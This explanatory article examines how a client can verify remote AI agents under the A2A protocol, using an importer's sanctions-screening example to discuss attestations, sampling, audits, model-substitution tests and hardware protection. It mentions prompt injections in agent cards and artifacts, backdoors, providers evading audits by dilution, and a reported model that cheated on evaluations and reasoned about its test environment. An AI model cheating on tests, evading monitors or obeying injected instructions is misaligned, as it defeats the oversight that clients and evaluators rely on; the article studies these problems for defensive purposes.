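Under the proposed rules, the attestation would be optional for agents, but a client would have to check for a valid one before delegating any task that its own policies treat as sensitive. The client would also have to get the attester's key from a source it already trusts, never from an address in the card. Otherwise a dishonest agent could make up an auditor, just as it can make up a skill. A2A could add all this as an extension.

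The researchers tested this rule in Alloy, as they did for context ownership, and it closed the gap in the model's logic. The model does not cover whether Example Audit is honest or whether it tested the agent on enough difficult names.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the attestation does not cover behaviour at run time. It ties together the skill, the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity, none of which has to change when the operator replaces the model. The auditor could test the agent in October, the operator could switch to a cheaper model in November, and the attestation would remain valid until March. Shorter validity periods would reduce this risk but require more frequent tests, which someone has to pay for. Skill attestation therefore reduces the importer's hidden-information problem but does almost nothing about hidden action.

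### Web services and human contractors are opaque too

Businesses routinely buy services whose workings they can't see. An importer doesn't watch its accounting firm's staff process its invoices, and an ordinary online screening service doesn't publish its code. If businesses accept this, it is fair to ask why a remote agent should have to reveal more.

Much of what makes those purchases reasonable also applies to a remote agent. The importer can sign a contract that sets a standard of care and makes the compliance firm pay for missed matches. It can ask other customers about the firm, and it can send a test batch that includes suppliers it knows are on a list. It can do all of this without seeing the agent's reasoning. The compliance firm also still has a reputation, assets and customers to lose, whatever software it runs.

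Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, likewise treat agents as an extension of ordinary software services, with the same need for discovery, pricing and trust. They see the appeal of opaque execution but think it makes it harder to debug, verify and assign liability. They expect production systems to need more monitoring data and better audit trails than A2A guarantees.

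A correct answer in a past test is weaker evidence of how the next task will go when the service is an agent than when it is conventional software. A conventional screening service that compares names by fixed rules gives the same answer every time, as long as its rules and list stay the same. Xiong and colleagues describe the shift to agents as one from deterministic to probabilistic components. A language model may flag a transliterated Russian name on Monday and pass it on Tuesday. Human contractors are inconsistent too, and clients deal with that by getting to know a particular person or firm over time.

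An agent's track record is harder to rely on than a person's because its operator can change the model without telling clients. An accountant who was careful last year probably has the same training and habits this year. The firm that runs the compliance agent can replace the model and keep the agent's name, address and good reviews. Online services also change without notice, but a new language model can alter many judgements at once, including ones the operator never thought to test. The importer could demand notice of model changes in its contract, but A2A does not provide a way to detect a breach.

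The largest difference is who chooses the delegate. Before a company uses an accounting firm or an online service, someone usually reads the terms and approves the purchase. An A2A client can find an agent and send it files within seconds, with no person involved. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* predicts that agents will increasingly hire other agents in open markets. In such a market, the importer's invoices may go to a firm that nobody at the importer has signed a contract with, asked for references, or even heard of.

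A client may choose an agent based on little more than its card. A2A has no standard registry of agents and no shared definition of any skill. According to Ghumare, a developer can either ask a language model to match a task to an agent or write a routing table, a fixed list of which agent handles each kind of task. If a model makes the match, it reads text written by the agents it is choosing between. Ghumare cites a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that such text can contain prompt injections, so a card could include an instruction to prefer its own agent. Xiong and colleagues consider validating cards at scale an open problem.

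This kind of open choice is probably rare for now, since API Evangelist found only 65 organisations that published a card. Companies can also limit the choice. If the importer's staff vet three compliance agents and put only those in the routing table, the purchasing agent still chooses without supervision, but only among firms the importer has checked and can hold to a contract.

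## Checking the result instead of the process

Vetting helps the importer decide which firms to trust, but it doesn't show whether an agent screened this particular batch properly. To find that out, the importer can check the result. If checking a result takes much less work than producing it, a client can mostly ignore how the agent produced it.

Bitcoin is an extreme case of a result that is much easier to check than to produce. Computers on its network try enormous numbers of inputs to find one whose hash, a short code computed from the input, meets a set condition. Anyone can then check the result by computing a single hash. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with running a language model, where checking an answer takes about as much computing as producing it.

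Sanctions screening is only partly easy to check. When the compliance agent flags a supplier, the importer can confirm the match with one lookup. To confirm all the cleared invoices, however, the importer would have to repeat the screening it paid for.

| Kind of check | Example task | What the client does | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | A formal mathematical proof, or a program that comes with tests | Runs the proof checker or the tests | Anything the formal statement or the tests leave out |
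| Sample | Screening 200 invoices | Redoes a random part of the work | Rare errors |
| Expert judgement | A legal opinion | Pays a specialist to assess it | Errors the specialist would also make |
| None in time | A ten-year forecast of demand | Waits for the outcome | Any error, until it is too late to act |

One job can fall into several rows. If the importer has the same sanctions list, it can check exactly whether a company's name appears there. It may need a specialist to decide whether two transliterated names belong to one company. If a sanctioned person secretly owns a supplier, the importer may learn this only years later.

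### Delegating only what the client can verify

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026) proposes a rule called "contract-first decomposition", under which a client delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a proof or an automated test.

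The importer could split its screening into 120 lookups, one for each supplier on each list, and spot-check any of them. But then, as with MCP, its own agent would have to plan the screening. A judgment about a transliterated name is also no easier to check alone than in a batch. And someone has to check that the lookups cover every supplier on every list, because if one supplier is left out, the other 118 lookups can still all pass.

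The rule works best for software, which often already has tests. Applied strictly, it would exclude much of the work people most want to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that tasks such as open-ended research need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive human oversight.

They describe four ways to verify a result. The client can inspect it or pay a trusted third party to do so. The delegate can supply a cryptographic proof that a specific program ran correctly on a given input. Or several agents can do the work, with a reward for those who give the majority answer. A cryptographic proof doesn't show that the input was the right one, so a program could correctly search last year's sanctions list and still return an outdated result.

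One proposal for handling errors that are discovered late is to have the delegate pay a deposit before starting. The client then has a fixed period in which to dispute the result. An error found after that period damages the delegate's reputation but no longer costs it the deposit.

According to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A is designed for coordination, not for safety against hostile agents. They find that it has no standard place for a cryptographic proof, a hardware attestation or a chain of signatures, and no structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before work starts. A2A also has no step for checking an artifact, but it doesn't stop the importer from checking one, so their claim that a client would accept a completed task without further verification goes too far.

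The paper predates version 1.0 of A2A, whose agent card does not have the prices and verifiers the paper describes. The main gap remains in version 1.0. An agent can put a proof into an open metadata field or define an extension for it, but clients have no common rule for what to expect there.

To fill the gap, Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a verification policy to A2A's task object. The client would state before the work begins which evidence it will accept, and an agent that could not produce it would have to decline. Adapted to the invoices, the field might look like this:

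```json
{
  "verification_policy": {
    "mode": "strict",
    "artifacts": [
      { "type": "lookup_log",
        "validator": "(address of a checking agent)",
        "signature_required": true }
    ],
    "escrow_trigger": true
  }
}
```

The last line links the evidence to a payment that a third party holds until the check succeeds. The field is meant as an illustration, not a finished design. It would specify what evidence the importer receives, but a log that the compliance firm writes and signs is still the firm's own account of its work.

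### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose the compliance agent wrongly clears 10 of the 200 invoices, and the importer rechecks 30 that it picks at random. The first recheck misses all the errors with probability 190/200, the second with probability 189/199, and so on. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives the chance that the importer finds nothing. In general, for N invoices with D errors and a sample of n, the chance of finding at least one error is

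P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the importer, that is 1 − C(190, 30) / C(200, 30), or about 81%. To reach 95%, it would have to recheck 51 invoices.

In a very large batch, removing one invoice barely changes the odds for the next, so the formula simplifies to P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, P is just under 95% with 58 checks and just over 95% with 59. The same 59 checks are enough for 20,000 invoices or two million, so the share of invoices that must be checked shrinks as batches grow.

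These formulas require a random sample, but the errors themselves can be clustered. If all ten wrongly cleared invoices came from one supplier, the importer's chance would still be 81%. The formulas also assume that the person doing the rechecks recognises every error in the sample. If a specialist catches only 80% of the wrong clearances there, the probability that 59 checks find at least one is about 91%.

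Sampling often misses rare errors. If one of 200 invoices was wrongly cleared, rechecking 30 of them finds it only 15% of the time. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the importer needs almost 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A clean sample therefore puts a likely upper limit on the error rate, but doesn't show that there are no errors.

Each recheck also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the client makes a cheap, rough check and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a better one. The importer might compare the number of flagged suppliers with previous months and call in a specialist only if the number looks odd.

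Even a good contract can leave the client and provider with nothing to gain. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces a result worth 2 to the client. Another model costs nothing to run but produces a worthless result, and the client can tell the two apart only through an inspection that costs 1. The good model would create a net value of 1, but the cost of the inspection would reduce it to 0.

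### When cutting corners pays

The importer may never catch most errors, but the risk of being caught can keep the compliance firm honest. In the simplest model, cutting corners pays when

s > p × F

where s is what the firm saves, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Suppose the firm saves €5 by using a cheaper model, which then wrongly clears ten invoices. With 30 rechecks and an 81% chance of detection, any penalty above €6.17 makes the cheaper model a bad bet. If the cheaper model made only one error, the penalty would have to exceed €33.

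This calculation assumes that an honest firm makes no errors. But a better model may make mistakes too, and the importer can't see what caused a wrong clearance. If the better model wrongly clears two invoices, the 30 rechecks have a 28% chance of catching at least one of them. Switching to the cheaper model then raises the firm's risk of failing the check by only 53 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed about €9.40 to deter the switch. A penalty for failing a check discourages cheating less when honest work fails more often.

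The chance of detection needed to keep a firm honest also depends on whether a firm that gets caught keeps its gain. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a firm gains V from a misleading report only if the client accepts it, and loses L if it is caught. Leaving aside the cost of writing the report, the firm does at least as well by being honest when p(V + L) is at least V, where p is the chance of detection. With a gain of €5 and a loss of €20, a 20% chance of detection is enough, compared with 25% if the firm could keep the gain.

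The firm must not be able to guess which invoices the importer will recheck. If the importer always took the first 30, the agent could screen those and skip the rest. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit when an agent is trying to game it. Lin and Zhang propose an open market for AI computing in which a random number, published only after delivery, determines which jobs are audited.

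The market also holds back each worker's recent earnings and confiscates them if an audit exposes cheating. A busy worker has more money at stake, so the market can audit a smaller share of its jobs. With a seven-day holding period, a 90% detection rate and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 audits per worker per day are enough to deter cheating, whether the worker handles 200 jobs a day or 20,000.

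But the scheme depends heavily on audits rarely condemning honest work. If honest workers will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income to wrong verdicts, an audit that catches 90% of cheating must condemn no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. If it condemns 1%, no audit rate both deters cheats and keeps honest workers, because more audits also mean more wrong verdicts. Lin and Zhang derived these figures from a simplified model of a network they propose, but the result should still concern the importer, because two competent specialists could easily disagree about more than one transliterated name in a hundred. Heavy penalties therefore suit exact checks better than matters of judgement.

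Saig and colleagues show that if there is no limit on what a client can promise to pay after an inspection, it can push its expected inspection costs towards zero by inspecting very rarely and making those payments very large. They consider this unrealistic and rule it out, for example by capping the payments. Penalties have a natural cap, since a firm cannot lose more than it owns.

### Planting cases with known answers

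Sanctioned suppliers are rare, so an agent that clears every invoice without screening the supplier may be right about 199 out of 200. Random rechecks would probably not expose it. The importer can do better by planting invoices from suppliers it already knows are on a sanctions list, which also spares it from redoing any screening. If the agent skips a third of all suppliers at random, five planted invoices have a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, chance of exposing it.

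The planted invoices must look like the rest, or the agent could treat them differently. They must also be as hard to check as the real ones, since an agent that catches exact matches may still miss a name transliterated from Arabic. The importer also needs to create new cases for later batches and keep the fake invoices out of its payments system.

Planting can also keep the checkers alert. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020) describes TrueBit, a system that pays verifiers for finding errors in other participants' computations. Verifiers would earn nothing if everyone worked honestly, so TrueBit occasionally injects errors for them to find. The importer could test its own reviewer in the same way.

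### Giving the same task to several agents

The importer could instead send the invoices to several compliance agents and compare the answers. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes a scheme in which the client gives the same job to randomly chosen delegates and pays them if their answers match. If the answers differ, the client sends the job to new random groups until the members of one group agree, then fines the delegates whose earlier answers were wrong.

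If three agents each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If they always err on the same cases, the figure is 10%, and the second and third agents add nothing. If a shared fault makes all three wrong in 5% of cases and independent errors account for the rest of each agent's 10%, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases.

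Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

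Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would produce. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56 on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

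n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

This number measures how much independent evidence the three votes contain. Hossain and colleagues point out that it does not predict how often a majority will be wrong. In their test, the majority was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the average single judge, at 92%.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different one. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Adding more members does not solve the problem either, because under the statistical model in *State-dependent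 error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), some error remains at any committee size when members' errors are positively correlated.

Asking the same agent again helps even less, because repetition cannot average out an error that the agent makes every time. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how people would vote, and Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

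A unanimous vote is not a safe reason to skip a recheck either. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates error rates for nine simulated workers who vote yes or no. Each normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared fault, such as a bad source, misleads most of them. A verifier rechecks about a quarter of the votes. When workers err 80% of the time during the fault, checking close votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for random checks. When that rate is 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, and the best policy starts with the unanimous votes, about 24% of which are wrong.

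Opacity makes all this harder for the importer to manage, because A2A does not show whether two compliance agents run the same model. Company names are a poor guide to whether models are alike. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Agents with different models can also share a fault, for example by consulting the same outdated sanctions list.

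In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimate from outputs alone how likely two models are to fail together. They compress the two models' responses separately and then together. If the combined file is hardly larger than either separate one, the responses share many patterns. After correcting for the mix of characters, they compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. But the method used 50 responses from each model to each of 100 prompts, and they have not yet tried it on agents with tools and memory.

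More simply, the importer can send the same planted cases to every agent and see whether they miss the same ones. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The importer should also send the planted cases to any language model it uses as a checker, since Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own.

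### What a correct result can hide

Using three compliance agents also means that three firms could leak the invoices. The importer could not detect a leak or a side effect by checking the artifact, even if the artifact were perfect. For example, an agent might have emailed a supplier to ask who owns it, and so warned a sanctioned owner that the importer was investigating. The importer would have to limit such harm in advance by sending fewer documents or barring the agent from contacting anyone.

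A dishonest delegate can also place a rare fault where the client is unlikely to look. Tomašev and colleagues warn of backdoors, hidden triggers that let someone exploit an artifact later even though it is useful now. A program with a backdoor can pass all its tests. In the invoice example, a corrupt firm might screen 199 invoices carefully and clear the remaining one for a supplier that had bribed it. If the bribe were large and the chance of detection were 15%, the penalty that deterred a €5 shortcut would be far too small to deter this fraud.

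If a language model checks the artifact, the artifact can contain text meant to manipulate the model. For example, a comment in the screening result could include an instruction for the purchasing agent to skip its rechecks. Tomašev and colleagues list this use of prompt injection among the threats from malicious delegates.

All of these checks also assume that an agent behaves the same way under test as it does at work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble with this assumption when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or breaking a task's rules. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested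 with the same agent software.

The measurement depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower. The model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

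METR had more evidence than an A2A client does, because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. An importer that scored only the artifacts could count successful cheating as good work. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which pre-release tests do not normally provide.

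## Establishing which model and code did the work

METR at least knew which model it was testing. The importer has to find out by other means which model screens its invoices, because A2A doesn't provide that information.

### Why the version matters

Suppose the compliance firm's contract names an expensive model. The firm would save money on every batch it gave to a cheaper one, a practice computer scientists call model substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, another company's model, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision to save memory and computing time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider may also reroute requests because the promised model is busy, so a substitution need not be fraud.

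The loss of quality can be large. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the three shadow services tested. The researchers also checked the identity of the model behind 24 endpoints, the addresses at which such services answer, and 11 failed. But individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services that the study identified. A compliance firm with a contract and a reputation has more to lose, so these rates are weak evidence about A2A agents.

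The importer's knowledge of an agent's faults can also go out of date when the model changes. If the importer learns from planted invoices that the agent misses names transliterated from Arabic, it can recheck those names itself, but a new model may miss Russian names instead. Cai and colleagues warn that even quantization or a little extra training might affect a model's safety or introduce biases.

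### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one answer rarely gives it away. Over many answers, however, each model has its own pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this to design a test that most later work builds on or competes with. An auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them:

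MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy P, y and y′ are two answers from the endpoint Q, k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and E is the average. The formula adds the average similarity among P's answers to the average similarity among Q's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between P's answers and Q's. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the result is zero.

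Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and let k be 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy gives the answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while the endpoint gives them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, two from the endpoint match with probability 0.42, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.39. The discrepancy is 0.54 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.18.

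Longer answers are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Because small samples also differ by chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled sets, the auditor concludes that the endpoint differs from the trusted copy.

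In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made. Power is the share of trials in which a test detects a real difference. For telling different models apart, the test had a power of 100% except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. A difference does not prove substitution, because a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can also cause one. But some differences were large. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

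### How providers escape detection and honest ones get accused

A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by replacing the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and describes the endpoint's answers as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where R is the cheaper model and ε is the share of requests that it handles. When Cai and colleagues mixed in 20% of answers from a quantized model, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, which is also how often it would accuse an honest provider.

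A provider can also recognise prompts that look like a test and send only those to the promised model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, since the provider can instruct it to give a false one. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how likely a token was according to the probabilities the model assigned. But an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and in March 2025 four of the eleven providers in their survey didn't release log probabilities.

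A test can also make the opposite error and accuse a provider that runs the right model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept five models unchanged and varied only the system prompt. The test by Gao and colleagues reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and for three of the five models a prompt of a single space was enough to cause this error. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied role prompts, randomness settings and retrieved documents, and the same test gave 29 false alarms in 30 trials. Both teams were promoting a rival method, but their results agree.

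Wang and colleagues tell models apart by the tools they pick rather than the text they write. They offer a model several functions that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record its choice. With 20 situations and 50 tries at each, they distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt cases. A provider could still escape detection by using the promised model for half of its requests.

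Fang and colleagues look for questions about obscure numerical facts that a model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Other models give those same answers less often. The auditor first measures how often the trusted model disagrees with its own earlier answers and sets an upper limit for that rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and the auditor asks an endpoint 100 questions. If the endpoint runs the right model, ten or more of its answers would differ from the earlier ones less than 3% of the time, so the auditor would count ten or more differences as a mismatch.

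The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price class or cheaper. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls or in the 30 trials with changed prompts and settings. In simulations of dilution, it detected 95% of cases once a budget model handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Fang and colleagues also audited 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to offer Claude models. An audit of an endpoint that claimed to run GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of finding suitable questions.

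*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses dilution by correcting for changes that affect a whole batch of answers, such as a different randomness setting, and then counting the individual answers that are still improbable for the promised model.

### Why these tests work poorly on A2A agents

All of these audits compare an endpoint that claims to offer a particular model with a trusted source of that model. An A2A agent doesn't have to name a model. Even if the compliance firm names its model, the importer would need a trusted copy of the whole agent for comparison, with the same system prompt, tools and sanctions list, and it usually can't get one.

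The artifact also reveals little about which model produced it. Two very different models may flag the same three suppliers, and the same model may flag a fourth after the firm updates its list. The importer can't use the method of Wang and colleagues because A2A does not show it which tools the agent picks. The importer could try to identify the model by its wrong answers to obscure factual questions, but a compliance agent might refuse to answer them or, if it has a search tool, look up the correct answers.

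Cost is another obstacle. A model endpoint charges a fraction of a cent for a short answer, while an agent charges for a whole task. If one screening costs €10, the 250 answers in a typical test by Gao and colleagues would cost €2,500.

Most of these tests also show only how an endpoint behaves over many requests. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the MMD test and a related method check whether outputs fit a model's distribution instead of verifying a particular run. Even if the endpoint passed such a test, the importer would not know which model had handled its 200 invoices.

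The importer can, however, compare the agent's results with earlier ones from the same endpoint, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Suppose the agent catches 18 of 20 difficult planted names in October but only 11 of 20 comparable new ones in November. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time. The importer would have good reason to ask the firm what it had changed, though the cause could as easily be a new prompt or sanctions list as a new model.

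### What a hardware report proves

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor that can sign a report of which code it loaded. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change it. Intel's version for server processors is TDX. NVIDIA extends the same protection to its AI processors with Confidential Computing.

In the invoice example, the compliance firm starts its agent inside such an area. The hardware computes a hash of the code as it loads, called a measurement. The importer then sends a random number, and the hardware returns a signed report that contains the measurement and that number. In simplified form, the report might look like this:

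```json
{
  "measurement": "9f2c71e1",
  "nonce": "7731",
  "publicKey": "(key created inside the protected area)",
  "signature": "(made with a key held by the processor)"
}
```

The importer checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If the firm has changed even one character of the measured code, the two values differ. The random number, or nonce, prevents the firm from sending a report from before the change. Verification software has to check the nonce correctly, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a flaw related to this step in existing reference code.

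The public key in the report connects the report to the artifact. Without that connection, the firm could run the approved agent on one machine to produce reports and a cheaper agent on another to do the screening. The approved code creates a key pair inside the protected area and signs each artifact with the private key. The importer checks the signature with the public key from the report.

The measurement covers only what the hardware or the measured code includes in it. If the agent downloads its system prompt or model weights after it starts, the firm can change them without changing the measurement. The firm can close this gap by having the measured code check a hash of each file before using it. Cai and colleagues add that clients need a way to obtain the correct hashes for the software and the model weights.

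Many agents send requests to a model company instead of running their own model. In that case, a report from the compliance firm's machine would show that the approved code sends its requests to that company's address, but not which model answered. For that, the importer would need a second report, from the model company's hardware.

### Keeping the code secret from the client

The importer cannot reconstruct the code from a measurement, so the compliance firm can prove which version it runs without revealing its prompt or name-matching method. But the importer still needs some reason to trust that version. An auditor can provide one by inspecting the code under a confidentiality agreement, building the program from it and publishing the resulting measurement:

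```json
{
  "agent": "Invoice Compliance Agent",
  "measurement": "9f2c71e1",
  "finding": "Searches the EU and US lists for every supplier; stores no invoices.",
  "auditor": "Example Audit Ltd"
}
```

After that, the importer only has to compare the measurement in each hardware report with the published one. This solves a problem with the skill attestations Lotfi and colleagues propose, which stay valid when an operator replaces the model. If the measurement covers the model, replacing the model changes the measurement, and the importer notices at the next check.

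The arrangement can also provide evidence that data has been deleted, which is otherwise very hard to prove. If the auditor confirms that the code never writes invoices to storage or sends them elsewhere, and the importer encrypts them so that only this code can read them, the firm has no other copy to delete.

The importer now has to trust the auditor and the chip maker instead of the firm's word. It also has to wait for a new audit whenever the firm fixes a bug or improves a prompt. If the firm updates its agent every week, it must either pay for weekly audits or let clients use versions that nobody has inspected. The firm could instead ask the auditor to approve only the parts that handle client data and enforce the firm's rules, and let the rest change more freely, but the importer would then know less about the quality of the screening.

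### The cost of hardware protection

The slowdown from encrypting data on its way to and from an AI processor depends heavily on the setup. On NVIDIA's H100 processor, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of output speed with one request at a time but less than 3% with 64 at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports overheads below 10% on the same type of processor, and these shrink with larger batches and longer inputs.

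Other tests found larger slowdowns. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models at a fixed rate of requests. Protection cut output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for the smaller model and from 994 to 820 for the larger one. An operator would need about 18% more capacity for the smaller model and 21% more for the larger one to do the same work. If computing accounted for the full €10 cost of a screening, protecting it would add about €2.

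The slowdown can be smaller on newer hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a performance loss of only 1% to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 with well-configured software, compared with 30% to 40% on some standard setups. Much of the slowdown came from the many small commands that the main processor sends to the AI processor, because encryption delays each one. Grouping the commands removed most of it. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured how the protection affects speed but did not test whether it holds.

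Producing the attestation reports need not slow the model down. *EnclaveX* (2026) added an attestation system to a model on NVIDIA's H200 and found that the model ran no slower than it did with encrypted mode alone. For a compliance firm, frequent audits may well cost more than the hardware protection.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken this protection several times. In 2025, they disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks work because current processors always produce the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address. An attacker who watches or redirects the memory traffic can therefore extract secrets. Chip makers can remove this weakness only by changing the hardware.

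*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recounts that the TEE.fail attack obtained a key that Intel's system uses to certify reports. Someone with such a key could sign a report for code that never ran. The same paper presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret used to derive their signing keys.

In A2A, the operator that the client wants to check may own the machine and have plenty of time alone with it. If the compliance firm runs its agent on a server in its own office, its staff could install a device like the one in TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* considers machines in closely guarded data centres more resistant to physical attacks. So if the importer can verify where a machine is, it could accept only reports from machines that a large cloud company runs, though it would then be trusting that company not to help the firm cheat. The importer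 should also reject reports from processors with known software attacks.

Despite these attacks, hardware attestation is useful against an operator that wants to save a few euros per batch. Tampering with a server takes skill and exposes the firm to far more serious consequences than secretly switching models. But a firm offered a large bribe might find the effort worthwhile.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's answer

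A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without relying on special hardware. First, the model's owner publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the weights combined with a random number:

c = Hash(m ‖ r)

Here m is the model, r is the random number, and ‖ means joining the two together. Outsiders can't work out the model from c, and the owner can't switch to another model later and still match c. For each answer, the owner computes a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. The client can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights.

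Producing the proof takes the most computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million parameters, far smaller than today's language models. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, that can produce proofs for language models. But these systems require the model to calculate with whole numbers only, which is inefficient on modern AI processors, and Guo and colleagues consider them impractical for real services.

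Ordinary calculations on these processors are hard to prove because they aren't exactly repeatable. Small rounding differences can change one token, which then changes the rest of the answer. Cai and colleagues saw this when they compared several commercial services with their own copies of two models. Even with random word choice switched off, the outputs didn't match exactly on any of 100 prompts.

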